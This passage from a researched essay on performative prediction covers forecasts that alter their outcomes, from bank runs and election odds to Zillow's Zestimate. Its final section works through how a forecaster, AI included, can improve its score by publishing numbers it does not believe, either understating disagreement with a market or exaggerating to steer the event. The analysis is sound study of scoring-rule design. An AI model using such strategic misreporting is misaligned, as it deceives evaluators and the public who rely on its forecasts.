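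To find that number, the forecaster has to know how drivers will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this includes how much people will believe the forecast. If only half as many drivers act on it, the slope is −0.25 and the correct forecast rises to 72%. A forecaster that becomes more famous may therefore have to change its forecasts even if traffic conditions have not changed.

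Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) also found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

A sudden jump in the reaction can also remove the fixed point. In the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, the reaction stays at the top of the square up to one half, where policy makers start to impose distancing. It then drops straight to the bottom, so it never meets the diagonal.

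The forecaster could choose at random between two nearby forecasts, such as 50% and 51%, publishing each half the time. Many infections would then follow every forecast of 50%, and few would follow every forecast of 51%. An evaluator who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten points would find that "50%" came true half the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that algorithms can find randomised forecasts that pass such checks however abruptly people react, and that the remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. But anyone who knew how policy makers react could tell from the published number what would happen, so passing the check is not much of an achievement here.

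Boeken and colleagues suggest a more useful solution: publish one forecast of infections with distancing and another without it. If the forecast affects infections only by changing the policy, both numbers can stay correct after publication.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

A continuous reaction guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

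f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if published. The formula is an illustration and does not describe any real bank.

Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 50%. The probability of a run becomes 47.6%, so the newspaper publishes 47.6% the next day, which lowers the probability to 44.6%. After ten updates the forecast is just under 12% and still falling towards 10%. If the newspaper starts with 70% instead, the forecast is 88% after ten updates and still rising towards 90%.

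The slope of the curve at each fixed point explains this. This slope is the influence a, the factor by which a small error grows or shrinks with each update.

| Correct forecast | Slope | What an update does to a small error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Shrinks it by 60% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 1.225 | Enlarges it by 22.5% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.64 | Shrinks it by 36% | 0.09 |

The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts exactly there. If it starts lower, it settles at 10%, and if it starts higher, it settles at 90%.

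The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the calm outcome. If a newspaper always ended up at 90%, its forecasting record would be excellent, but many banks would fail.

Comparing the newspaper with an earlier market price doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a contract on the run trades at 50 cents, and depositors treat that price as they would a published forecast. The probability of a run is then 47.6%, so the price is nearly right. When the newspaper announces 90%, depositors believe it instead, and the probability rises to 90%. The newspaper's edge over the earlier price, m0, is 0.16, and it would have been the same if the newspaper had announced 10%. The newspaper had no information that traders lacked, so its edge comes entirely from its influence.

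Palacio-Vera contrasts bank runs with traffic jams. Drivers want to do the opposite of what most others do, so a forecast tends to defeat itself, and the main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without it. Depositors want to do the same as everyone else, so a forecast they fully believe can come true even if the forecaster was wrong about what would have happened without it.

A correct forecast can also be nearly useless. When the newspaper forecasts 60%, its expected loss is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Perdomo proves that in more extreme cases, a forecaster can be calibrated on its own forecasts and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though other forecasts would have made the outcomes much more predictable.

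### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as "performative prediction", a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). They consider a model that makes many predictions at once, such as how likely each visitor to a website is to click on a video. If the site promotes the video to visitors with a high predicted chance of clicking, more of them will click, so the model affects the data that developers will use to judge it.

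A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when the evaluator tests each model on the data that model would produce. For a single probability and a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, but the optimal forecast is often not one of them.

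Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same formula could describe clicks on a video. Suppose a singer's fans click on her video 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the click rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the click rate to 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83.3%, although it raises the click rate to only about 76.7%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable forecast, because the fans' clicks are more predictable at the higher rate.

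Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a change into learning, which means predicting people's present behaviour better, and steering, which means changing their behaviour so that it is easier to predict. Moving its forecast from 75% to 83% makes the site worse at predicting present behaviour, which adds 0.0069 to its loss, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0111.

In the bank-run example, the optimal forecast is 100%. The probability of a run would then be 94.6%, and the expected loss would be 0.054, lower than at any of the three fixed points.

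Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their model on the latest data, deploying it and repeating the process. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ.

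For a single probability scored by Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the slope a stays safely between −1 and 1. The traffic forecast meets this condition. If the forecaster starts at 90% and always publishes the latest probability, the forecasts are 90%, 45%, 67.5% and about 56%, and their distance from 60% halves each time. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the loss never reaches its stable value exactly, so developers stop when the updates become small enough.

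If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a forecast. In the Covid example, a forecast of 0% leads to many infections, so the next forecast is 100%. That forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, so the next forecast is 0% again. The bank-run curve also fails the condition, because its slope exceeds 1 around 60%. Repeated updating still settles in that case, but the final forecast depends on the starting one.

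Data from a stable model can't show that another model would have been better, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A newspaper that has settled at 90% never finds out what depositors would do if it published 10%. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a prediction market with many small traders also settles near a fixed point, because no trader is big enough to gain by steering the outcome. A contract on the bank run could therefore trade at 10 or 90 cents and be accurate at either price.

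Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, apply these ideas to forecasts of prices. In their model, the most widely used valuation model puts the price of an asset at r, and the market price s moves according to

ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW

The first term pulls the price towards r, and the second adds random movements. If r is constant, the price closes an average share k = 1 − e^(−εt) of its initial gap from r by time t, where k is the pass-through. When k reaches 0.8, the variance of the price is about 30% of what it would have been without the pull. The valuation model has therefore moved the price towards its valuation and made the price easier to forecast, whether or not the valuation was right to begin with.

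Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that a stable strategy exists. In their simulations, traders who allow for the pull do better than those who ignore it, but they assume the pull rather than measure it in real trading. Zillow's published estimates of house values may pull sale prices in a similar way.

### Policymakers who react to prices

Regulators and central banks watch market prices for signs of trouble, so a forecast that moves a price may also change policy. Suppose an AI company forecasts a 70% chance that a bank will fail. The price of a contract that pays out if the bank fails jumps, the regulator notices and guarantees the bank's debts, and the bank survives. The company's Brier loss is 0.49, while a rival that forecast 10% has a loss of 0.01. The company's forecast may have saved the bank, but an evaluator who looks only at the outcome will rate the rival as the better forecaster.

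If traders expect the regulator to react, the price may stop working as a warning. *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) describes this problem for a bank's bonds. Suppose a troubled bank's bonds are worth $60 without a guarantee and $95 with one, and the regulator gives a guarantee whenever they trade below $80. A trader who sells at $60 triggers the guarantee and loses $35, and one who buys at $95 prevents it and loses the same amount. No price is correct, for the same reason that no forecast was correct in the Covid example.

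Siemroth also shows that random trading can sometimes solve the problem. If the regulator can't read the traders' information perfectly from the price, the traders can still profit from that information, so some of it reaches the price.

In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) found a similar problem for central banks. Suppose a central bank sets interest rates so that private forecasts of inflation always equal its 2% target. If it succeeds, everyone forecasts 2% whatever is happening in the economy, and the bank can no longer use the forecasts to decide how to set rates. Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of this kind is usually incompatible with an equilibrium in which everyone's expectations are rational. They conclude that a central bank needs its own model of the economy.

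Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, considered a company board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose replacing the chief executive would add $20 to the value of a share, and the board wants to do so only if a share is worth less than $70 under the current one. A share worth $65 under the current chief executive will trade at $85 if traders expect a replacement. A share worth $85 under the current chief executive will also trade at $85 if traders expect no replacement, so the board can't tell from the price whether a replacement is needed.

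The board can solve this problem by having some information of its own. If its own estimate is always within $10 of the truth, it can tell $65 from $85 and so work out the exact value from the price. Bond and colleagues find that decision-makers with less precise information may intervene too often or too rarely, and that those with very poor information can't reliably learn from the price. They suggest adding a prediction market on whether the decision-maker will act, which would help to separate the traders' opinion of the company from their guess about the board.

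Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that regulators would look for a very low price at Citibank before stepping in, but that "if the market expects intervention, the price might go up." *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) finds that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices, because prices then reflect more of what traders know. Economic forecasters face a related problem. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that a forecaster who is unsure how a policymaker will react may minimise their squared error by publishing a biased forecast.

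These theoretical results don't show how often a price has changed a policy. Measuring that is hard because prices and policies affect each other. Bond and colleagues warn that a researcher who ignores this could find only a weak relationship between prices and interventions even if regulators rely heavily on prices.

### Voters who see the odds

A published election forecast can move voters towards the candidate who seems to be winning (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who seems to be losing (an underdog effect). It can also lower turnout, because people may not bother to vote if they think the result is settled.

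Even a small change in turnout can matter in a close race. Suppose a candidate leads by 52 to 48 and the usual error in the forecast margin is about 4 points, so the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. If 1% of the leader's supporters stay at home because they see that forecast, the lead shrinks to 3.5 points and the chance falls to 81%.

*Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, reports the best-known experiments on how election forecasts affect voters. People who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain about the result than people who saw the expected vote share, and many confused the two numbers. In a game where voting cost money and players earned a reward if their side won, fewer people voted when the stated odds were far from even. The paper also reports that survey respondents who expected a decisive result in 2016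 were less likely to say they had voted. The survey result is only a correlation, and the game had smaller stakes than an election, so we can't use either to estimate how many votes a forecast changed in 2016.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner. Rebecca Morton and colleagues studied a reform that ended this practice in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015). They estimated that knowing the exit polls cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. That is a very large effect, but an exit poll on election night leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast published weeks earlier.

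Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied daily postal voting in Geneva before Swiss referendums and found that turnout rose sharply just after the release of a close poll. In the United States, Alan Gerber and colleagues ran two field experiments before elections for governor, described in *One in a Million* (2020). They showed some voters a poll with a close race and others one with a wide gap. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but there was little sign that they affected turnout.

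It is no clearer which way votes move. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports continuing dispute over whether bandwagon or underdog effects are the norm, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters see polls or early results. An evaluator therefore cannot be sure of even the sign of *a* before an election.

None of these studies measured the effect of a prediction-market price or an AI forecast on a real election. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that prices may affect elections more through donors, journalists and party leaders than through ordinary voters, because a public price gives them a common number to act on. After the Biden–Trump debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price for Biden withdrawing from the race rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Donors and party officials could see the price while deciding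 whether to keep supporting him.

This is plausible, but those people had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to one another. Nechepurenko accepts that the size of the effect is an open question and that the debate case doesn't show that the market caused the panic. He also proposes an index of how much "social force" a price move should have, based on how long the move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how many traders are behind it. He applies it to three events from 2024, but two of the three inputs are partly rough judgements. The index is also untested, because he doesn't compare the scores with what donors or officials did.

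He also suggests that Polymarket's election price had its greatest public influence in the summer of 2024, when it was still much easier to move than in October. However, his measure of influence relies on media citations, and a price can appear in many articles without changing anyone's decision.

### People who can decide the outcome

One person can sometimes decide how a contract settles. On an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet about $84,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket on which words would be said on the call. Armstrong later wrote he had done it spontaneously after a colleague posted a link to the market.

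The market clearly changed the outcome here. An AI that had studied Coinbase's earlier calls and given "Web3" a 20% chance would have had a Brier loss of 0.64, however good its research. But Armstrong was reacting to the market's existence and would probably have read out the same words at any price. In such a case, the influence a of a published forecast could be zero even though the bets changed the event.

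A forecast has more influence when someone can make money by making it wrong. In the running example, publication moves the price of Yes from 50 to 66 cents. Before publication, someone who could prevent the event could have bought No for 50 cents and made 50 cents a contract. Afterwards, No costs 34 cents and the profit is 66 cents. A forecast that pushed Yes to 90 cents would raise the profit to 90 cents. The total gain depends on how many contracts are for sale at those prices, so the incentive is smaller in a thin market. Kalshi's rules forbid this kind of trading, but people still try it, and Kalshi has fined a political candidate for betting on his own candidacy.

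A person can also change the official record of an event without changing the event. In November 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the war in Ukraine, shortly before Polymarket contracts that relied on the map were settled. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, and the institute, a US research group, later removed it. If an evaluator took the outcome y from the market's settlement, an AI that correctly forecast no advance could have scored worse than one that forecast an advance.

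## When sale prices follow a published estimate

An evaluator can check an estimate of a house's value only against the sale price, and the buyer and seller may both have read the estimate before agreeing on that price.

Researchers have measured this problem best with the Zestimate, a free estimate that the US property website Zillow publishes for more than 110 million homes. Evidence from 2019 shows that the Zestimate had a large influence on list prices, although Zillow states in *What is a Zestimate?* that it "does not set or influence a home's list price" and is meant to "track the market, not drive it".

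### From the estimate to the sale price

An owner who plans to sell can look up the Zestimate and choose a listing price with it in mind. Once the home is listed, Zillow revises the estimate using the listing price. Buyers see both numbers before they make an offer. Zillow then uses the sale price in its estimates for similar homes, whose owners may look up those estimates when they decide to sell.

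In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured these steps. They recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Estimates and listing prices would correlate even if owners ignored Zillow, because both reflect features such as a fourth bedroom. Fu and colleagues therefore used three updates to Zillow's algorithm, in April, June and October 2019. Suppose an update gives more weight to floor area, so the estimates for large homes rise overnight. If the listing prices of large homes rise at the same time, the estimate is the likely cause, since owners had no other reason to revalue floor area that week.

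A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733% on average. The effect was 0.579% when Fu and colleagues used only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the method is most reliable. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with the listing price held constant.

The effect on sale prices is much less certain than the effect on listing prices. It comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, the effect falls to 0.054% and is no longer statistically significant. It also leaves out buyers who paid more because the estimate had raised the asking price.

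Other evidence suggests that published estimates have some effect on sale prices. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and found that prices responded to changes in the estimate that had nothing to do with the home. People relied on the estimate more when their own information made it harder to agree on a price.

Zillow's estimates also follow listing prices closely. In Pittsburgh, the average estimate in Fu and colleagues' data rose from $223,000 before listing to $249,000 afterwards, closing about 85% of the gap to the average listing price of $253,000. The figure was 92% in Boston and 65% in Austin. The averages after listing cover slightly fewer homes. Zillow has a good reason to use the listing price, because it can reflect improvements the owner knows about, such as a new kitchen, that may be missing from Zillow's data.

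### Why errors fade

An error shrinks each time it goes round this loop. If the estimates in a neighbourhood are 10% too high, listing prices will be about 7.3% too high. Even if Zillow copies those listing prices in full into its estimates for similar homes, the next listings will be only 5.4% too high, and the ones after that 3.9%. The error keeps shrinking because each round passes on only part of it, as with the fixed points whose slope is below one. An error in a single home's estimate fades even faster, because Zillow averages over many similar homes.

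Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the homes' price estimates by an average of 20% in one week. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The researchers call such disturbances short-lived, but 60 weeks is a long time for people who have to buy a house during that period.

The simulation may also understate how long an error lasts. Its sale prices respond to the estimate at a rate of 0.081 but don't depend on the listing price, whereas real sale prices move almost in step with listing prices. If simulated sale prices followed listing prices one for one, and the 0.081 response to the estimate were added, up to about 85% of an error would carry over into each new round, so the error would still fade, but more slowly.

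Fu and colleagues used the pandemic as a test with real sales. When the US declared a national emergency in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their asking prices in some zip codes, and unexpectedly low prices in others. They then compared homes listed later in these two groups of zip codes. In July and August, listing prices were about 5% higher in the zip codes where the earlier sale prices had been unexpectedly high. By November and December, that gap was about 2% and no longer statistically significant, and the gap in sale prices had disappeared.

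This fits the simulation, but the standard errors at the end of the year were around 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a lasting effect of a few percent. The shock also came from buyers, not from a faulty estimate. The test therefore shows that disturbances faded in a market where people used the Zestimate, but not whether they would have faded sooner if nobody had used it.

### What Zillow's error rates measure

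In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* by Firks (2026), an Illinois estate agent, quotes the newest figures, from Zillow's update of August 8, 2026, as 1.78% and 7.20%. For homes on the market, Zillow compares the sale price with the last estimate it showed before the buyer and seller reached a deal, when the algorithm already had the listing price. Firks advises sellers to write down the estimate before they list, because afterwards it is "closer to an echo" of their own asking price.

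The measured error can depend heavily on when the estimate is taken. Sacramento Appraisal Blog gives the example of a home listed and estimated at $380,000 that sells for $350,000 after several price cuts. The original estimate was almost 9% too high, but if the estimate followed the cuts down to $355,000, Zillow would record an error of 1.4%.

The fair benchmark for an estimate of a listed home's sale price is the listing price, just as a ForecastBench entrant has to beat the market price in its prompt. Zillow compared first listing prices with its estimates from the same day across 1,951,999 sales in 2016. It found that the listing price was above the sale price 68% of the time and the estimate was above it 42% of the time. These percentages don't show which was closer to the sale price.

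Scoring the estimate published before listing removes the echo, but that estimate can still influence the sale price. Suppose a home would be listed and sold for $500,000 without any published estimate, and Zillow's estimate before listing is $550,000, or 10% too high. The closer the sale price moves to the estimate, the smaller the error an evaluator measures. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates and found that adding $10,000 to an estimate raised the sale price by about $1,500. The table applies that result and the two listing-price effects to the example.

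| How the sale price responds | Sale price | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the estimate | $500,000 | 10.0% |
| It rises by 15% of the $50,000 error | $507,500 | 8.4% |
| It follows the listing price one for one (effect of 0.579) | $528,400 | 4.1% |
| It follows the listing price one for one (effect of 0.733) | $536,200 | 2.6% |

If Zillow then revised its estimate to close 80% of the remaining gap to the listing price, the estimate's error while the home was on the market would be only 0.5%, even though the buyer would have overpaid by $36,200.

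It is extreme to assume that sale prices move one for one with the estimate's error, because buyers can refuse to pay an inflated asking price and the owner may have to cut it. The 15% result suggests that sale prices reflect only a small part of the error. If so, Zillow's error rate before listing is close to the true rate. The two bottom rows show how misleading the pre-listing rate could be if sale prices reflected more of the error.

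An evaluator also can't recover old estimates from the history chart on Zillow's website. Fu and colleagues explain that the chart shows what the current algorithm would have estimated from the data available at the time, which can be very different from the estimates people saw. They say earlier research on the Zestimate largely relied on these charts.

### Estimates that earn too much trust

Malik and Manzoor's main contribution is a theoretical model of what happens if people decide how much to trust the algorithm by looking at its published accuracy. Let k be the weight that buyers and sellers give to the estimate, which is also the share of the estimate's error that passes into the sale price. Let e be the algorithm's typical true error, and s the typical error in people's own valuations. The error that the company measures is then given by

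measured error² = (1 − k)² × (e² + s²/6)

The s²/6 is the disagreement that remains after bargaining, under the model's assumptions. People choose k by comparing the measured error with their own:

k = s² / (s² + measured error²)

Suppose e and s are both 10%. Before anyone sees the estimates, the company measures an error of 10.8%. Once it publishes the estimates and that figure, people give the estimates a weight of 46%. The measured error falls to 5.8%, so people raise the weight to 75%. The measured error then falls to 2.7%, and they raise the weight to 93%. Eventually people rely on the algorithm completely and the measured error is zero, although the true error is still about 10%. Sale prices have also become less accurate. They now typically miss the home's value by 10%, whereas bargaining without the algorithm would have brought them to within about 4%.

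According to Malik and Manzoor, complete reliance is always a possible end point, and it is the only one if the algorithm's true error is less than about twice people's own. An algorithm can therefore win complete trust even if it is worse than the people who use it. (The paper also concludes that reliance makes the algorithm's true error larger, but this depends on adding a small term that the preceding equation says to subtract.)

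This model is consistent with the evidence that errors fade. Malik and Manzoor expect a mistake about one home to weaken over time, and they predict no price bubbles because the mistakes are unrelated across homes. In their model, new errors keep appearing as tastes change and as the algorithm overlooks features of particular homes. The company can't see those errors because sale prices now agree with its estimates.

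The model assumes that people believe the published accuracy and don't allow for the feedback. Malik and Manzoor argue that better-informed users would reduce the problem without removing it. But Zillow launched the Zestimate in 2006, and the reliance they measured was only 15%. People also visit the house, talk to agents and look at what neighbouring houses sold for, and they evidently still give most of the weight to those things.

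Malik and Manzoor also point to a major update of the algorithm in June 2021. The average error against sale prices fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet Zillow widened the range it displayed around each estimate from 22.69% to 24.66%. They suggest the old ranges were overconfident. That is plausible, but Zillow could have widened them for many other reasons.

### Influence that helps buyers and sellers

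An estimate can distort its own accuracy figures and still benefit the people who use it. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a 2025 paper by Runshan Fu, Yan Huang and three colleagues, used data on 4,027 homes listed in Pittsburgh in 2019 to model how people search for, price and sell homes, then compared outcomes with and without the Zestimate. *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports average gains of 5.94% in buyers' surplus (the home's value to the buyer minus its price) and 4.36% in sellers' profit.

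Both sides can gain because the estimate makes sellers surer of what their home is worth, so they can hold out for a buyer who really wants it instead of accepting the first reasonable offer. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more than rich ones, even though their estimates were less accurate, because people there had been more uncertain to begin with. Yu suggests that the Zestimate may also reduce racial disparities in house prices by providing less biased information.

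Sellers made a higher profit on only 44% of the homes whose estimates were too low. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* adds that estimates that are too high can make homes take longer to sell.

These gains come from a model, since nobody observed Pittsburgh in 2019 without the Zestimate. According to Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, the model treats the estimate as unbiased and leaves out bidding wars and buyers who compare several homes at once. Miller also gives slightly lower gains, 5.4% for buyers and 4.2% for sellers. The direction of the result is believable, because a rough valuation is very useful to someone who sells a house once in ten years, but the exact percentages are less certain.

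### What carries over to faster markets

Measured error works the same way in any market. If a forecaster predicts a share price and the pass-through is k, the measured error is (1 − k) times what it would have been if the forecast had not moved the price. A system that echoes the latest price just before the evaluator scores its forecast against the next one will also look accurate, whether it forecasts house prices or share prices.

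The 0.733 figure does not apply to shares. It describes how owners set the asking price of a unique house that they may sell once in a decade. Malik and Manzoor contrast this with a share in IBM, which has millions of identical copies that trade every day. Someone who thinks IBM is overpriced can bet against it, as professionals presumably did with the shares that fell back after Jim Cramer recommended them. Nobody can bet against the price of one particular house in Pittsburgh, so an overpriced house may sell to a buyer who believes the estimate, and no later trade will correct the price for years.

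Traders can correct a bad forecast within minutes, but an algorithm that learns from prices can also learn many times a day from prices its own forecasts have moved, whereas Zillow has to wait for homes to sell. Averaging also gives less protection than it does for Zillow, whose errors partly cancel across similar homes. A popular AI forecast of one share or contract gives all its readers the same error at once.

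## What a forecaster gains by misreporting when its forecast has influence

A forecaster that wants the best possible score may publish a number it does not believe. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive only if the forecast cannot change the event or the benchmark. When it can change one of them, simple algebra gives the false report that scores best and the forecaster's gain from it.

### Understating a disagreement with the market

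Suppose an evaluator measures a forecaster's edge over m1, the price after traders have reacted. The forecast doesn't affect the event. In the main example, m0 is 0.50, the forecaster knows that q is 0.70, and k is 0.8, so an honest forecast moves the price to 0.66 and leaves an edge of only 0.0016. A forecast closer to 0.50 would be less accurate, but it would also leave the price further from the truth. The forecaster therefore wants to minimise

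(p − q)² − (m1 − q)², where m1 = m0 + k(p − m0)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − q = k(m0 − q)/(1 + k)

which is −0.089 here, so the best report is about 0.611. The price stops at 0.589 and the edge is 0.0044, nearly three times the honest one. Understating its view costs the forecaster 0.0079 in accuracy, but it costs the market 0.0107. As k approaches 1, the best report approaches the midpoint between the old price and the truth.

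An evaluator would struggle to prove dishonesty, because a cautious forecaster that weighted its own estimate at 56% and the market price at 44% would also publish 0.611.

The calculation assumes that traders react mechanically, closing 80% of any gap they see. If they know how the forecaster is misreporting, they can work backwards from 0.611 to 0.70 and push the price to 0.66 anyway. The forecaster then does worse than if it had reported honestly. But each point in the published forecast now moves the price by 1.44 points, which lets the forecaster gain from an outright lie. A forecast of about 0.15 would send the price to zero and give the forecaster an edge of 0.19 over it. Traders who expected such lies would stop following the forecasts, so a forecaster known to misreport should have a low pass-through.

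For a single forecast, scoring against m0 removes the incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can't change a price from before publication. The incentive returns when it publishes repeatedly on the same question. Suppose it forecasts on Monday and Tuesday, and the evaluator compares each forecast with the price just before it. Monday's forecast then helps to set Tuesday's benchmark. If no other news arrives, the forecaster does best by publishing 0.611 on Monday and 0.70 on Tuesday, for a total edge of 0.0444, compared with 0.0416 if it publishes 0.70 on both days. Any contest that scores a series of public forecasts this way has the same weakness.

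### Exaggerating to make the event more predictable

Now suppose that publication changes the event and the evaluator uses the plain Brier loss, with no market price involved. A forecast of 0.70 would be correct if published, and each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by 0.2 points:

q = 0.70 + 0.2(p − 0.70)

The expected loss, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², becomes 0.56 − 0.92p + 0.6p². It is lowest when p is about 0.767, which raises the true probability to about 0.713. This forecast overstates the probability by more than five percentage points, but its expected loss is 0.2073, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast. The loss is lower because the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), falls by 0.0055, while the exaggeration, (p − q)², adds only 0.0028.

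More generally, if h is the forecast that would be correct when published, the best report is

h + a(2h − 1)/(2 − 4a)

for a below one half, or 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives a version of this formula that also allows for audits. The table shows how quickly the exaggeration grows when h is 0.70.

| Influence on the event (a) | Best report | True probability after publication | Expected Brier loss |
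|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.2095 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.2073 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.2010 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.1800 |

Using the pre-publication price as a benchmark does not solve this problem. The forecaster's best report p then satisfies p − q = a(p − m0), so it exaggerates its disagreement with the market. If the market price is 0.90 and everything else is as before, the best report is 0.633. Publishing it lowers the true probability to 0.687, which makes the market price less accurate than it would have been.

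### Why honest reports are almost never the best ones

A small enough exaggeration improves the forecaster's expected score, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the misreport while the benefit from reducing the event's uncertainty grows in direct proportion to it. In the example, moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the true probability to 0.702. The penalty is 0.008², or 0.000064, while the event's uncertainty falls by about 0.0008, more than twelve times as much.

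A fixed point is a forecast that still matches the event's probability after it is published. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the forecaster's best report. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a varied family of smooth curves, the probability of an exception is 0. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 50% under the Brier loss.

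They also limit how far the best report can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no question scored by Brier loss, the limit works out as

|p − q| ≤ a × |p − 0.5|

where a is now the strongest influence at any forecast. The error can therefore never exceed half of a. The example reaches the limit exactly, since 0.2 × 0.267 is 0.053.

The log score is less vulnerable to misreporting than the Brier loss. Its largest possible error is about 0.22a instead of 0.5a, and the best report in the example is 0.752 instead of 0.767. It also never rewards claiming certainty about an event that might not happen, whereas the best report under the Brier loss is often exactly 0 or 1.

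A specially designed rule can reduce misreporting further on yes-or-no questions. Under any smooth proper rule, the best misreport equals a times the ratio of the benefit of a more predictable event to the penalty for a small error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make this ratio as small as one likes at every probability, but they also prove that every rule with this guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. To keep the error below one point when a is 0.2, the exponential rule would punish a small error near 75% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 25%. A human expert would hardly bother with the low-stakes questions, and an AI trained on this rule might learn very little from them.

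Even then, the forecaster would have an incentive to bring about one fixed point rather than another. In the bank-run example, a scoring rule whose stakes rise with the forecast would favour a forecast near 90% over one near 10%.

For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For any proper rule, some public reaction of a given strength will make the report with the best expected score wrong by an amount roughly proportional to that strength. A rule can make the error arbitrarily small with two outcomes because the forecast is a single probability, and the stakes can rise steeply as that probability changes. With more outcomes, the forecast can change in many directions, and the stakes can't rise steeply in all of them at once.

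Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five outcomes to see how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes, and found the report with the best expected Brier score in each of the other 948. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, and in the middle half of cases it was between 0.042 and 0.138. Overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7 gives a distance of about 0.100. Errors tended to be larger when the influence was stronger, and larger still when the honest forecast was far from an even split.

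These random reactions give the forecaster far more influence than most real forecasters would have. When it switches from being certain of one outcome to being certain of another, the true probabilities change to an unrelated set. The published regression line implies an average influence of about 0.56, measured in the most sensitive direction. The 0.100 figure is therefore a poor guide to the errors of a typical public forecast.

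### Lying about the option nobody takes

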